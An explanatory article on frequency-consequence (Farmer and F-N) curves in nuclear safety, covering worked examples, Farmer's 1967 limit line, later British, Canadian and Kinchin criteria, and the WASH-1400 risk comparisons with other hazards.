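# Farmer Curves and Frequency-Consequence Diagrams as an Alternative to Single Risk Metrics

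## What does a frequency-consequence curve show that a single number does not?

A frequency-consequence curve is a graph of how often accidents happen, or might happen, against how much harm they do. Safety engineers draw such curves for nuclear reactors, chemical plants, dams and flood defences. Harm is often measured in deaths, and the graph is then called an F-N curve. Its height F at each number N on the horizontal axis is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. Some engineers call frequency-consequence curves Farmer curves, after F. R. Farmer, who in 1967 proposed a limit line on such a graph for reactor accidents.

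The main alternative to the curve is a single number, such as the average number of deaths per year. A single number is easier to compute, compare and write into a rule, but it leaves out most of the information in the curve, as a small worked example shows.

### The terms, and the usual single numbers

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines frequency, in a 2016 guide to frequently asked questions, as the average number of occurrences per unit of time, usually a year. If a power station loses its outside electricity supply with a frequency of 0.05 a year, the average gap between losses is 20 years, though two could still fall in the same month. At 0.0001 a year the average gap is 10,000 years, far longer than any plant will run, but an analyst can still use the frequency to calculate a probability for any chosen period. In its 2013 glossary of risk terms, the NRC warns against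 using "frequency" and "probability" interchangeably, because only frequency has a unit (per year). Their values are nearly equal for rare events over a single year.

Consequence is whatever measure of damage the analyst picks, for example deaths, radiation dose or money.

Estimates of frequency and consequence usually come from probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which lists the ways a plant can fail and estimates both for each. The analyst starts from an initiating event, such as a broken pipe, a fire or an earthquake, and follows what happens as safety systems and operators succeed or fail. A Level 1 PRA stops at the condition of the reactor core, and a Level 2 PRA stops at the release of radioactive material from the plant. An F-N curve for a reactor needs a Level 3 PRA, which continues to the harm outside the plant.

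Nuclear regulators often stop before calculating consequences and use point metrics, each of which is a single number. Core damage frequency is the total frequency of all accident sequences that end in fuel damage serious enough to threaten public health if the radioactive material escaped. Large early release frequency covers a narrower class of accidents, in which a rapid, unmitigated release leaves the containment building before emergency measures can protect the people nearby, so that early deaths are possible. The NRC uses the first as a stand-in for a neighbour's risk of dying of cancer years later, and the second for the risk of prompt death. Both metrics count accidents past a threshold but don't measure how far past it each one goes. For example, a reactor beside a city can have the same core damage frequency as one in a desert.

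Individual risk is the yearly chance that a particular or average person dies from the hazard. Societal risk is the total effect on a population, especially from accidents that harm many people at once. *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook from TU Delft, gives the example of a car with a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of causing a death through technical failure. With 1,000 such cars on the road, the average is 0.01 deaths a year. With 10 million, it is 100, although the risk to each owner is the same. Those 100 deaths would occur one or a few at a time, but the yearly total doesn't show how many people might die in a single accident.

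Expected fatalities, the long-run average number of deaths per year, is the most common single number for societal risk. *Risk metrics*, a set of definitions from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, lists it as "potential loss of life". If everyone in a group faces the same individual risk, expected fatalities is that risk times the size of the group.

### Four accidents and their curve

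Imagine a plant with four types of accident. The last column of the table is the one that goes on an F-N curve.

| Accident type | Deaths (N) | Frequency per year | Frequency × deaths | F(N), frequency of N or more deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01111 |
| B | 10 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00111 |
| C | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.00011 |
| D | 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |

We fill that column from the bottom. Only type D kills 1,000 or more, so F(1,000) is 0.00001. Types C and D both kill at least 100, so F(100) is 0.0001 + 0.00001 = 0.00011. Adding B gives F(10) = 0.00111, and adding A gives F(1) = 0.01111, the frequency of any fatal accident. The resulting curve is a staircase that starts at 0.01111 for one death, drops to 0.00111 for 2 to 10 deaths, drops again after 10 and after 100, and ends at 1,000. TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, from the same textbook, builds a curve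 from two accidents the same way.

Expected fatalities are the sum of frequency times deaths, here 0.04 a year, which is also the area under the staircase. If the area is divided into columns one death wide, there is one column of height 0.01111, then 9 of height 0.00111, 90 of height 0.00011 and 900 of height 0.00001. Their areas add up to 0.01111 + 0.00999 + 0.0099 + 0.009 = 0.04. The totals match because an accident with 1,000 deaths adds its frequency to each of the first 1,000 columns, which is the same as multiplying its frequency by 1,000.

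The rule holds for smooth curves too. Beninson and Lindell, in *Critical Views on the Application of Some Methods for Evaluating Accident Probabilities*, derive it by integration by parts. If T(Q) is the probability of a consequence greater than Q, and f(Q) is the probability density, then

∫ T(Q) dQ = ∫ Q f(Q) dQ = E(Q),

with both integrals running from zero to infinity and E(Q) standing for the expected consequence. So anyone who has the curve can work out the single number. The reverse is impossible, as a second plant makes plain.

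Accidents at the second plant each kill one person and happen 0.04 times a year, so its expected fatalities are also 0.04 a year. If 10,000 people live near each plant and share the danger equally, each person's individual risk is 4 in a million per year at both plants, so individual risk doesn't distinguish them either. Their curves, however, are very different. The second plant's curve is at 0.04 per year for one death and zero for two or more.

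If both plants run for 40 years and accidents occur independently at constant rates, each plant will kill 1.6 people on average. At the first plant, there is a 64% chance that nobody dies over that period, but also a 1-in-2,500 chance of an accident that kills a thousand people, which a local emergency planner would want to know about. At the second, there is about an 80% chance of at least one death and less than a 1% chance of more than five. The standard deviation of yearly deaths, which measures how much they vary around the average, is 3.3 at the first plant and 0.2 at the second.

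The average consequence of a rare, severe accident can be far from any possible outcome. Beninson and Lindell took one accident from a German reactor study, with a collective dose (the radiation dose summed over everyone exposed) of 420 million man-rem and a probability of 5 in 10 billion per year for 25 reactors. The expected dose is 0.2 man-rem a year, with a standard deviation of about 10,000, but the actual dose would be either zero or 420 million. They accepted averages for traffic accidents and common diseases, where the average is close to what happens every year and a health authority can use it to plan hospital beds.

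Nearly all F-N curves have logarithmic axes, on which each equal step multiplies the value by ten. On ordinary axes the four-accident curve would be unreadable. If the bottom axis were a metre long, type A would sit one millimetre from the corner, and if F(1) were a metre high, F(1,000) would be less than a millimetre high. Logarithmic axes space the four accidents evenly along a nearly straight line. However, readers can no longer judge the expected fatalities from the area under the curve, and a gap between two curves now represents a ratio, so two lines that look close together may differ by a factor of two.

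### Three plots that look alike

Beninson and Lindell wrote because physicists and engineers kept confusing graphs that look similar. The graphs plot likelihood on the vertical axis and consequence on the horizontal axis, with a line or a cloud of points falling from left to right.

One is a scatter plot of single accident sequences, each placed at its own frequency and consequence, so the plant above has four points. A limit on this plot applies to one accident at a time. If a regulator allowed no accident to contribute more than 0.01 expected deaths a year, all four types would pass, but the plant's total would be four times that figure. The height of each point also depends on how the analyst groups accidents. Splitting type D into ten variants, one for each of ten wind directions, would put each new point at a tenth of the old frequency without making the plant any safer.

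A frequency density plot looks similar but has a different unit. The analyst sorts accidents into bands of severity and divides the frequency in each band by the band's width. If type D covers accidents with 500 to 1,500 deaths, its density is 0.00001 divided by 1,000, or 0.00000001 per year per death. Frequency is the area under this plot, not its height.

The F-N curve is the cumulative version, which plots the total frequency of all accidents with N or more deaths. It never rises from left to right, and splitting type D into variants with the same death toll does not change it.

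Confusing a cumulative curve with a density curve leads to large errors. A cumulative (F-N) curve that falls as 0.01/N has a density that falls as 0.01/N². At 1,000 deaths, the cumulative curve gives 0.00001 and the density gives 0.00000001, so a reader who mistook the density for an F-N curve would think the disaster a thousand times rarer than it is. Beninson and Lindell found that even early uses of Farmer's line did not make clear which kind of plot it belonged to.

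### Risk as a list of scenarios

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) is the standard statement of the view that the curve is the risk and the average is only a summary of it. Kaplan and Garrick begin with three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? The answer is a list of scenarios, each with its likelihood and damage, which they write as triplets (s, p, x). They define risk as the whole list. Sorting the scenarios from least to most damaging and adding up the likelihoods from the bottom of the list gives what they call a risk curve. The table above is a list of this kind with four rows.

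Each scenario is a category, since "pipe break" covers breaks of many sizes, so a smooth curve is drawn through the staircase. On logarithmic axes, the curve typically bends downwards. It flattens at the left near the likelihood of any damage at all and falls at the right towards the greatest possible damage.

Kaplan and Garrick objected to defining risk as probability times consequence, and wanted to replace "times" with "and". Multiplying the two can give a rare disaster the same value as a frequent mishap, though they considered these "clearly not the same thing at all". The NRC has used their definition ever since, though it admits that some of its documents still characterise risk as the product. Paté-Cornell's *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (2025) still cites them for the quantitative approach and describes risk by the probability distribution of the outcomes.

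Under this definition, it is not always possible to say which of two plants is riskier. At one death the second plant's curve is higher (0.04 against 0.01111), but from two deaths upwards the first plant's is higher, so the curves alone do not rank them. Kaplan and Garrick make the same point about a similar pair of designs. An analyst can force a ranking by giving each size of accident a weight and taking the average, but only with "a great loss of information". They would rather show the decision-maker both designs, say how much more the better one costs, and ask whether it is worth the money. That is sensible advice for a buyer, but a regulator who has to pass or fail a hundred plants needs a rule, and this is the best argument for a single number. A limit line on the graph is another kind of rule, though somebody must decide how steeply it should fall, which depends on how much worse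 one large accident is than many small ones.

Another problem is that no list of scenarios is complete. Kaplan and Garrick add a row called "other" and estimate its frequency from the fact that no such scenario has occurred in all the years of operation so far. But a clean record over a few thousand reactor-years is weak evidence about accidents that might happen once in a million reactor-years, and Kaplan and Garrick explain much less about how to estimate the number of deaths for that row.

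### From one curve to a family

So far the example has treated its frequencies as known, but nobody knows the frequency of a reactor accident that has never happened. Kaplan and Garrick therefore distinguish frequency, which is how often an observer would see an accident if the plant ran for millions of years, from probability, which is a degree of belief. Observing the plant for that long would produce one curve. Since nobody can do this, the analyst has to assign probabilities to many possible curves.

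The analyst gives each scenario a probability distribution over its frequency, adds these distributions up from the bottom of the list, and draws the result as several curves labelled by percentile. For any level of damage, the analyst is 90% confident that the true frequency of damage at that level or worse is no higher than the value on the 90th-percentile curve.

Suppose the analyst knows the other three frequencies exactly but is uncertain about type D, and puts the 5th percentile of its frequency at 0.000001 and the 95th at 0.0001, with a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) between them. The median is still 0.00001. The outer curves spread apart toward the right of the diagram, where the worst accidents are. At 1,000 deaths they differ by a factor of 100. At one death they run from 0.011101 to 0.0112, a difference of under 1%, because small, common accidents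 make up nearly all of the total frequency.

Uncertainty also raises the average. For a core damage frequency with these same percentiles, the NRC calculates a mean of 0.000027, well above the median, because the long upper tail raises it. With that mean, Type D would account for 0.027 expected deaths a year instead of 0.01, and the plant's total would rise from 0.04 to about 0.057. Someone who saw only the totals could not tell whether the increase came from a more dangerous plant or a less certain estimate.

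Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about the underlying rate of accidents, and aleatory uncertainty is the randomness in when they happen. The spread between the percentile curves shows epistemic uncertainty. The NRC nevertheless defends using the mean for everyday decisions because it is easy to compute and compare with a limit, and because it responds to the width of the distribution. When the agency's staff wrote the guidance on changes to a plant's licence, they discussed using two criteria, such as the mean and the 90th percentile, but chose the mean alone.

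Specialists disagreed about whether percentile curves mean anything when the inputs are expert judgement. Beninson and Lindell argued that the accuracy of a subjective probability can hardly be measured except by another subjective probability. H. Hoertner, defending the German study in the discussion printed with their paper, replied that an analyst who may use subjective estimates may also use subjective bounds. Beninson accepted subjective probabilities as long as they were coherent with one another. But he objected that analysts were mixing failure statistics with judgement without the Bayesian methods this requires, so the limits they printed were not confidence limits in the strict sense.

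## What did Farmer propose in 1967, and how should his line be read?

F. R. Farmer was a safety expert at the UK Atomic Energy Authority when regulators judged a reactor by a few accidents chosen in advance. The designer had to show that the plant could survive a "design basis accident", such as the sudden break of a large coolant pipe, without serious harm to people outside. A related idea was the "maximum credible accident", the worst one that experts believed could really happen. Assessments did not cover anything worse.

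Nobody had a clear test for which accidents were credible, and an accident just outside the boundary was ignored even if it was almost as likely as one just inside, which counted in full. The approach also drew attention away from smaller accidents. A reader who had designed British reactors in the 1960s made this point in an unsigned comment under NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history of American risk assessment. He recalled that most reactor safety systems need to be reliable because of accidents that are less severe than the maximum credible one but happen more often.

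In 1967 Farmer graphed the probability of accidents against their consequences in "Siting Criteria: A New Approach", a paper for a symposium of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, quotes his aim of analysing "a spectrum of events with associated probabilities and associated consequences". Farmer had begun to describe risk in terms of probability and consequence at a UN conference in Geneva in 1958, a year after a fire in a reactor at Windscale, in north-west England, spread radioactive material across Europe. According to Mangeon, Foasso and Travadel (2019), in *L'aube du risque acceptable*, he held that zero risk does not exist and that no risk is unacceptable from the outset, because engineers can make an accident rarer, less harmful or both.

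The word "siting" in the title mattered because Britain is densely populated. A rule based only on the size of the worst release would have kept reactors far from the cities that needed the electricity, while a rule that also included probability might allow them to be built closer.

### The line and its slope

Farmer's graph has logarithmic scales on both axes. The horizontal axis is the amount of iodine-131 that an accident releases, in curies (an old unit of radioactivity). The vertical axis is the accident's frequency per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). A straight line slopes down from left to right, with "high risk" above it and "low risk" below. An analyst plots each accident as a point. If the point lies above the line, the designer has to make the accident rarer or the release smaller.

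The line had a slope of -1.5, according to Griesmeyer and Okrent in *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria* (1981), a review of early proposals for the US Department of Energy. A release ten times larger therefore had to be about 32 times rarer. Wellock explains that Farmer made the line steeper because he believed the public was more averse to one large accident than to many small ones. Mangeon and colleagues add that he wanted the slope to follow the public's tolerance of radioactive releases, judged partly by the number of deaths they might cause. The slope was therefore a judgement about people's attitudes, not a result derived from reactor physics.

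The table compares that slope with a slope of -1. Both lines start from a release of 1,000 curies once in 1,000 reactor-years, a point chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Release (curies) | Maximum frequency per year, slope -1.5 | Frequency × release | Maximum frequency per year, slope -1 | Frequency × release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.000032 | 0.32 | 0.0001 | 1 |
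| 100,000 | 0.000001 | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000003 | 0.03 | 0.000001 | 1 |

For each accident on the line, frequency times release gives the average number of curies it contributes per year. At a slope of -1.5, each tenfold increase in the release cuts this contribution by a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of ten). The four accidents add up to 1.45 curies a year, and more than two thirds of that comes from the smallest. Adding rows for larger releases would never bring the total above 1.47. At a slope of -1, every row contributes one curie a year, so the total is 4 and would keep growing with each new row. The total then depends on where the table stops. Beninson and Lindell point out that there is a physical limit, since a reactor can't release more iodine than the plant contains.

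The 1957 Windscale accident released an estimated 20,000 curies of iodine-131, according to *The Nuclear Reactor Accident at Windscale-October, 1957*, an appendix to a British report on radiation hazards. Investigators based the estimate on iodine found on the ground and on air filters. The release of caesium-137 was only 600 curies. Cows ate contaminated grass, and officials banned the sale of milk from an area of about 200 square miles, for up to 44 days in the worst places. The highest estimated dose to a child's thyroid was 16 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation). The lines in the table allow a release of this size at most once in 89,000 reactor-years at a slope of -1.5, or once in 20,000 at a slope of -1. In a country with 100 reactors, those limits equal one such release in about 900 years and one in 200 years.

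Along with the line, Farmer proposed a single-number safety criterion of fewer than 0.01 premature deaths per reactor-year. At that limit, 100 reactors would cause one premature death a year on average. The line applied to individual accidents and the criterion to the plant as a whole, so Farmer didn't offer the line as a complete replacement for a single metric.

An analyst can't calculate deaths from the size of a release without knowing the site. The number of deaths from 10,000 curies depends on the wind and on how many people live downwind, and Farmer's line includes neither. Griesmeyer and Okrent note that an analyst has to work out the deaths, property damage and individual risk separately for each site.

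At the same symposium, Adams and Stone, of Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board, proposed limiting only the risk to an individual, regardless of the size of the accident. They thought an added risk of death acceptable if it was smaller than the existing differences in death rates between England, Wales, Scotland and Ireland. They rejected limits on the total number of casualties because that number depended so heavily on the size and conditions of the release that the uncertainty would obscure any difference between sites.

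Beattie (1975) later examined what Farmer's line would mean for siting. He assumed that a reactor met the line and calculated the harm around it, including cancer deaths and the economic loss from contaminated property. Moving the reactor from a semi-urban British site to a remote one changed the probability of a given degree of injury or damage by less than a factor of ten. He judged the highest risk to any individual negligible compared with everyday risks. His results support the view that the site matters less than the safety of the reactor, but they depend on the reactor meeting the line, which is the hardest part to demonstrate.

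### The change to a slope of -1

Griesmeyer and Okrent report that later British papers, by Beattie and others in 1969 and by Farmer and Beattie in 1976, gave the line a mathematical interpretation and a slope of -1 instead of the original -1.5. Beninson and Lindell describe even the 1967 proposal as a line of equal expected consequence, which would require a slope of -1.

The unsigned comment on the NRC history gives one explanation for the change. The commenter says that in April 1968 his chief engineer handed him Farmer's paper and told him to use it to optimise the design of a new type of British reactor. He found the criterion impossible to use in its original form and decided he needed to assess the risk of the whole plant. He says he persuaded Farmer, through intermediaries, to accept whole-plant analysis, change the slope from -3/2 to -1, and set the limit for releases below 1,000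 curies on a "good neighbour" basis. This is one man's anonymous recollection more than forty years later, though the two slopes match those in Griesmeyer and Okrent.

With a slope of -1, the line no longer expressed the aversion to large accidents that had led Farmer to make it steep. But the arithmetic was simpler, because every accident on the line now contributed the same expected release. Engineers could add these contributions together if they knew how many accidents to count.

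### Splitting one accident into ten

The main weakness of the line, at either slope, is that an analyst can turn a fail into a pass by splitting one accident into several.

The line with a slope of -1 in the table permits a release of 10,000 curies at a frequency of up to 0.0001 a year. Suppose a reactor has ten similar coolant pipes, and a break in any of them would release 10,000 curies. If the analyst lists "coolant pipe break" as one accident with a frequency of 0.0005 a year, that frequency is five times the limit, and the reactor does not meet the criterion.

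A second analyst lists the breaks separately, one for each pipe. Each break has a frequency of 0.00005 a year, half the limit, so the reactor passes. The pipes are the same, so the total frequency is still 0.0005 a year and the expected release is still 5 curies a year, compared with 1 curie a year for a single accident on the line.

The second analyst may be acting in good faith. Good risk assessment breaks broad categories into specific failures, so a more careful study produces more points, each at a lower frequency. A reactor could go from failing to passing only because somebody studied it in more detail.

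Farmer expected that only a few accidents at any reactor would lie near the line, and that they would cause most of the premature deaths. If so, the total could not be many times larger than the contribution of a single accident on the line. But the line did not require this. The later British assessments assumed that analysts could group accidents so that one group occupied each tenfold band of frequency and release, up to some largest release. With this grouping, the ten pipe breaks would count as one accident again, and the reactor would again fail the criterion.

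Beninson and Lindell suggest another fix. If a plant has n possible accidents and the regulator wants their total expected consequence to stay below E, the regulator can hold each accident's expected consequence below E/n. For the ten pipe breaks, this lowers the line by a factor of ten, to 0.00001 a year at 10,000 curies, and each break's frequency is then five times the limit.

This lower line keeps the total acceptable, but it can reject a plant whose total is already acceptable. A different reactor might have ten accidents, nine of them almost impossible and one at half the original limit. Its expected release would be about half of E, yet the last accident would lie above the lower line. In such cases the analyst has to add up the contributions instead of relying on the graph. The method also requires a known number of accidents, but the size of a release can vary continuously, and there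 may be no natural list to count.

Cox and Baybutt (1982) wanted to replace the line with a cumulative limit, the kind that applies to an F-N curve. In the pipe example, the frequency of releasing 10,000 curies or more is 0.0005 a year under both lists, so the reactor fails a cumulative limit of 0.0001 a year either way.

Cox and Baybutt thought regulators needed to consider the average risk, any particularly high-risk accidents, how quickly probability fell as consequences grew, and the effect of frequent small accidents. They argued that a cumulative curve of a suitable shape could cover all of these, but that Farmer's line could not adequately account for overall risk. They reported that British practice supplemented the line with separate, qualitative limits on overall risk.

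Their criticism is correct if the line applies to single accidents. Such a line is still practical, because a designer can compare one accident with it before anyone has analysed the rest of the plant. Designers can't show that a plant meets a cumulative limit until they have analysed every important accident, and a plant may exceed that limit without any single accident being responsible. But for a regulator deciding whether to license a finished design, the total matters more.

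### Reading the line as a density or a total

Four years later, Munera and Yadigaroglu (1986), in *On Farmer's Line, Probability Density Functions, and Overall Risk*, disputed the idea that the line was only a limit on single accidents. They sorted limit lines by whether they were based on separate accident sequences, a probability density or a cumulative curve, and concluded that Farmer's line and its later versions were densities. On this reading, the overall risk that the line represents can be calculated, which would answer the objection that the line gives no information about total risk.

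Beninson and Lindell had already rejected this reading because its units didn't match Farmer's vertical axis, which was a frequency per reactor-year, not per reactor-year per curie. They thought the line made more sense as a cumulative curve. The design aim they quote from Farmer is a maximum probability for a release of a certain size, which they took to mean that size or more. That aim fixes only one point on a cumulative curve. The rest of the line seems to come from keeping probability times release constant, which makes sense for single accidents but is arbitrary for a cumulative curve, and they suspected that somebody had confused the two.

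The choice of reading changes the numbers a good deal. The earlier line with a slope of -1 can illustrate this. It runs from 1,000 to 1,000,000 curies, and the allowed frequency at Q curies is 1/Q per year.

If Farmer's line limits each accident separately, it does not limit the total expected release. Four accidents on the line, one in each row of the table, would give an expected release of 4 curies a year, and forty would give 40.

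If it is a cumulative limit, with no releases above 1,000,000 curies, the expected release is the area under the curve. From zero to 1,000 curies the curve is flat at 0.001, which adds 1 curie a year. The rest is

∫ (1/Q) dQ = ln(1,000) ≈ 6.9,

with the integral running from 1,000 to 1,000,000. The total is 7.9 curies a year.

If Farmer's line is a density per curie, the same integral gives the total frequency of accidents instead. That would mean 6.9 releases a year of more than 1,000 curies, or one every seven or eight weeks, which no regulator could have intended. Beninson and Lindell's complaint about units is therefore substantive.

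Reading the line as a density per tenfold band of release gives a much more sensible answer. Each band contributes 1 curie a year, so the three bands between 1,000 and 1,000,000 curies contribute 3. This reading is close to the British practice of placing one group of accidents in each band, and it is probably the best way to defend Munera and Yadigaroglu's conclusion. It requires agreement on the width of the bands, because halving them would let twice as many groups sit on the same line.

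So the same line can imply a total of 3 curies a year, 7.9 curies a year, or no particular total, depending on how it is read. Farmer's original wording suggests a limit on each accident, since Griesmeyer and Okrent describe the line as a way to judge the estimated frequency of any particular accident. The density reading is better understood as a fix that later analysts made so they could calculate a total.

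### Canada's dose bands and Kinchin's curves

In late 1978, a Canadian working group proposed safety requirements that dealt with splitting directly. It submitted them to the country's Atomic Energy Control Board for CANDU reactors, the Canadian heavy-water design. The group measured accidents by the radiation dose to an individual and divided the doses into bands. The analyst had to list every accident, estimate its frequency and dose, and add up the frequencies within each band. No sum could exceed its band's limit. For whole-body doses, the limits ran from 0.1 a year for doses up to 0.05 rem (an older unit of radiation dose) to 0.000001 a year for doses of 30 to 100 rem.

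Under this rule, splitting a pipe break into ten pieces does not change the result, because all ten fall in the same band and the analyst adds them together again. A smaller problem remains at the edges of the bands, where a slight change in the calculated dose can decide whether a plant passes, because an accident with a dose of 31 rem counts towards a much stricter limit than one with 29 rem.

Cox and Baybutt classed Canadian practice as cumulative, whereas Griesmeyer and Okrent describe a separate sum for each dose band. Adding the band limits from the highest band downwards gives a cumulative limit, which is the maximum frequency of any given dose or higher within the range. However, the cumulative and band rules are not the same, because a plant can meet the cumulative limit and still exceed the limit for one band.

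The Canadian group also barred analysts from assuming that a special safety system, such as automatic shutdown or emergency cooling, would be unavailable less than one time in a thousand, even if their calculations showed a lower figure. This limit made some allowance for uncertainty and forced designers to work on both preventing accidents and limiting the damage.

Griesmeyer and Okrent found that earthquakes and sabotage were hard to fit into a scheme built around equipment failures, and that the proposal left unclear how to ensure a complete list of accidents or how to treat human error. The measure of harm was also limited, because the group wanted to keep the chance of a lethal dose to any nearby resident below one in a million per reactor-year but did not restrict how many residents might receive such a dose in the same accident.

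In proposals of 1978 and 1979, G. H. Kinchin of the UK Atomic Energy Authority's Safety and Reliability Directorate moved to counting deaths. He treated early deaths, which follow soon after an accident, separately from delayed deaths from cancer. For each type, he proposed a limit on individual risk and a frequency-consequence curve for the number of deaths in the population.

Kinchin allowed delayed deaths to be 30 times as likely as early ones. He reasoned that people would rather die later than immediately, although he recognised that a radiation-induced cancer takes more years of life from a young person than from an old one. He found it hard to justify a factor smaller than 30 between dying today and dying in ten years. The resulting limit on individual risk was three times the upper end of the range that the International Commission on Radiological Protection had suggested.

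For the early-death curve, he proposed that the total risk from nuclear reactors should be roughly comparable with the risk from meteorites. He assumed that Britain would have 100 reactors and gave each one a hundredth of the total. The curve for delayed deaths used the same factor of 30. Meteorites are a cautious choice because they kill hardly anyone, but the comparison doesn't show what risk people would accept from a power station that also benefits them. The limit for a single reactor also depends on a guess about how many the country will build.

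Under Kinchin's criteria, a reactor has to meet all four limits at its particular site, so the strictest limit there determines whether it passes. Because the limits apply to deaths, the same reactor could pass on a remote coast and fail on the edge of a city. Its accidents would be at the same points on Farmer's graph in both places.

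## What did the WASH-1400 risk comparisons show, and why were they disowned?

Three years before Kinchin compared reactors with meteorites, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the same comparison in its *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which most engineers call WASH-1400 after its report number. The study plotted the frequency-consequence curve for nuclear power alongside those for air crashes, fires and earthquakes. By its estimate, reactors were thousands of times safer than most of these hazards. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary that made this comparison.

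### Replacing WASH-740

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1957, when Congress was considering a law to compensate victims of reactor accidents, the AEC published an upper limit on the damage in a report called WASH-740. If a reactor lost its coolant and both the emergency cooling and the containment failed, 3,400 people could die and property damage could reach $7 billion. The AEC put the probability at about one in a million per reactor-year, based only on a poll of experts.

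Wellock recounts that a 1965 update raised the worst case to perhaps 45,000 deaths because reactors had grown. Working from very little operating data, one contractor concluded that a major accident would occur no more than once in 500 reactor-years, which would still allow two a year among 1,000 reactors. A second estimate ranged from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million billion per reactor-year. AEC staff considered these estimates useless, and the agency did not publish the update.

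In the early 1970s a senator asked for the WASH-740 update, a lawyer for anti-nuclear groups threatened to sue for it, and a court ordered the AEC to consider a broader range of hazards in its environmental reviews. In 1972 the agency recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate the probabilities of accidents as well as their consequences. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, wrote that a study of consequences alone "would be another WASH-740 with the risk still unquantified".

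Hanauer wanted a tool for regulators, but some of the AEC's leaders also wanted good publicity. Commissioner James Ramey added a section comparing nuclear risks with everyday ones, and Wellock traces the executive summary to that section. So the agency had planned a favourable comparison before anyone had calculated the nuclear curve.

### From two reactors to a curve for 100

Rasmussen's team of about 60 people spent three years and about $4 million on the study. They analysed two plants, one of each main American reactor type. For each plant, they traced the possible accidents on branching diagrams called event trees. To find the probability of each branch, they used fault trees, which work backwards from a failed system to the pumps, valves and human errors that could have caused it.

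The team then sorted the accidents by the size and timing of the release. One category for the pressurised-water reactor, in which 70% of the core's iodine escaped, was estimated to occur 8 times per million reactor-years. Finally, they combined the releases with weather records, census data and an evacuation model, giving 140,000 combinations.

WASH-1400 estimated the frequency of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, or once in 200 years for the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have by about 1980. This was 50 times the one-in-a-million figure that the AEC had long assumed, but the most likely core melt would kill nobody. The estimated frequency of an accident with 10 or more early deaths was 1 in 3 million per reactor-year, so only about one core melt in 150 would be that bad. The frequency was 1 in 10 million for 100 or more deaths and 1 in 100 million for 1,000 or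 more. The largest estimated toll was 3,300 early deaths, at about 1 in a billion.

That worst case is almost the same as the 3,400 deaths estimated in WASH-740. WASH-1400 mainly added an estimate of its probability, which was very small.

To get a curve for 100 reactors, Rasmussen's team averaged the results for the two plants they had studied and multiplied by 100, which treats every reactor as equally dangerous. They thought this would overstate the risk, since most of the 100 would be newer than those two plants, and they warned against extending the result to 1,000 reactors.

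### The comparison with other hazards

The executive summary compares the average time between accidents for several hazards in the United States. The last column below, from a later chapter of the study, gives the evidence behind each figure for 1,000 deaths.

| Hazard | 100 or more deaths, once in | 1,000 or more deaths, once in | Evidence for the 1,000-death figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air crashes | 2 years | 2,000 years | Estimates for crashes into crowds |
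| Fires | 7 years | 200 years | Extrapolation; the deadliest US fire since 1900 killed 602 |
| Explosions | 16 years | 120 years | One explosion worldwide in 1925–1971 |
| Toxic gas | 100 years | 1,000 years | Calculation for chlorine tank cars |
| Hurricanes | 5 years | 25 years | Two US storms in 1900–1972 |
| Earthquakes | 20 years | 50 years | Extrapolation; the deadliest US earthquake since 1900 killed about 750 |
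| Meteorites | 100,000 years | 1,000,000 years | Calculation |
| 100 reactors | 100,000 years | 1,000,000 years | Calculation |

The summary concluded that non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people. The table roughly supports this for the man-made hazards taken together. Their frequencies of events killing 1,000 or more people add up to 0.015 a year, about 15,000 times the reactor figure. But the ratio for individual hazards ranges from 500 for air crashes to over 8,000 for explosions.

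Wellock says that critics attacked the summary for comparing well-quantified risks, such as air crashes, with very uncertain nuclear ones. The criticism is fair at 100 deaths, where there were many crashes to count. At 1,000 deaths, most of the non-nuclear figures are also estimates. No air crash in the study's records had killed more than 200 people. Chlorine releases from rail accidents had killed one person in 50 years, so the whole chlorine curve came from a model of a ruptured tank car. For dams, the team checked their extrapolation with a rough calculation. They assumed 20 dams above large populations, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing per year, and a 50% chance that a failure would kill 10,000 people, which gives one such disaster in 1,000 years.

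The team at least had records of smaller crashes, fires and dam failures to extrapolate from, but it had no record of even the first step in a major reactor accident. American commercial plants of this type had run for only about 200 reactor-years, without melting any fuel. From that record, the team could conclude with 95% confidence only that melts occurred less than about once in 67 reactor-years. The study's estimate was 300 times lower. Confirming it from operating experience alone would take 60,000 reactor-years without a melt, or 600 years with 100 reactors.

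### Adding the later cancers

The nuclear curves count only deaths soon after the accident, according to a footnote in the executive summary. The team left out later deaths for consistency, because it had no figures for delayed deaths from fires, explosions and the other hazards. But radiation can cause fatal cancers decades later, and the team estimated many more of these deaths than early ones.

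The summary lists cancer deaths in a separate table, as deaths per year. An accident with a frequency of one in a million per reactor-year would cause 170 cancer deaths a year, compared with the 17,000 a year that would normally occur in the 10 million people exposed. Most of the extra deaths would occur between about 10 and 40 years after the accident, so the total is roughly 30 times the yearly figure. The next table gives totals converted this way for 100 reactors.

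| Frequency for 100 reactors | Early deaths | Later cancer deaths per year | Total over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10,000 years | Fewer than 10 | 170 | 5,100 |
| Once in 100,000 years | 100 | 500 | 15,000 |
| Once in 10 million years | 3,300 | 1,500 | 45,000 |

With cancers included, 100 reactors would cause an accident with 1,000 or more deaths at least once in 10,000 years, instead of once in a million years. Air crashes of that size would be at most five times as frequent as reactor accidents, rather than 500 times, and the nuclear curve would no longer match the one for meteorites. Reactors would still look safer than fires, hurricanes and earthquakes, but by factors of at most 50, 400 and 200 respectively.

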